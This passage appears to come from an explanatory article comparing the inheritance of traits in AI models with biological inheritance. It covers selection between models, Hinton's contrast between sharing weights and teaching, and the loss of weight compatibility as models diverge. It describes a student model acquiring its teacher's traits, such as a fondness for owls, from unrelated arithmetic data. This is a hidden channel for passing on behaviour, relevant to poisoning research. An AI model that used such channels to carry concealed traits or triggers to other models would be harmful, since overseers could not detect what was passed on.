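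According to Dalla Riva, selection between models can restore such a distinction if it also rewards performance on a second set of tasks where the distinction matters. Small models trained on translations of three books, including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, behaved as the theory predicts, but Dalla Riva presents them as laboratory organisms and does not claim to model leading systems. The theory also depends on selection acting on the right tasks. If developers compare descendants only on mathematics, they have no reason to prefer one that has lost a fault in medical advice.

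### Sharing weights and teaching

In public lectures, Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the paper that named distillation, has contrasted how digital models and brains share knowledge. Copies of a digital model can learn from different data and then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights, because each weight has the same role in every copy. No two brains are wired the same way, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's brain. People can only teach each other, and the learner has to adjust their own brain until they can do what the teacher does. Hinton compares this to distillation and considers it a much slower way to share knowledge.

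Teaching between models can pass on more than teaching between people. If a student model started from the same weights as its teacher, it can pick up something like the teacher's love of owls from unrelated material such as arithmetic exercises, which would not happen in a human classroom.

A descendant can also lose the ability to share weights with its relatives, because weight transfers become less reliable as two models diverge. Animal populations can similarly lose the ability to interbreed and exchange genes, but this usually takes far longer. The two C57BL/6 strains could still interbreed after sixty years apart. In OLMo 2, transferring the weight changes from fine-tuning an early checkpoint damaged a later checkpoint from the same training run. Someone who expects to need a source's later corrections therefore has a reason to move their own work to each new version before the differences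 build up.
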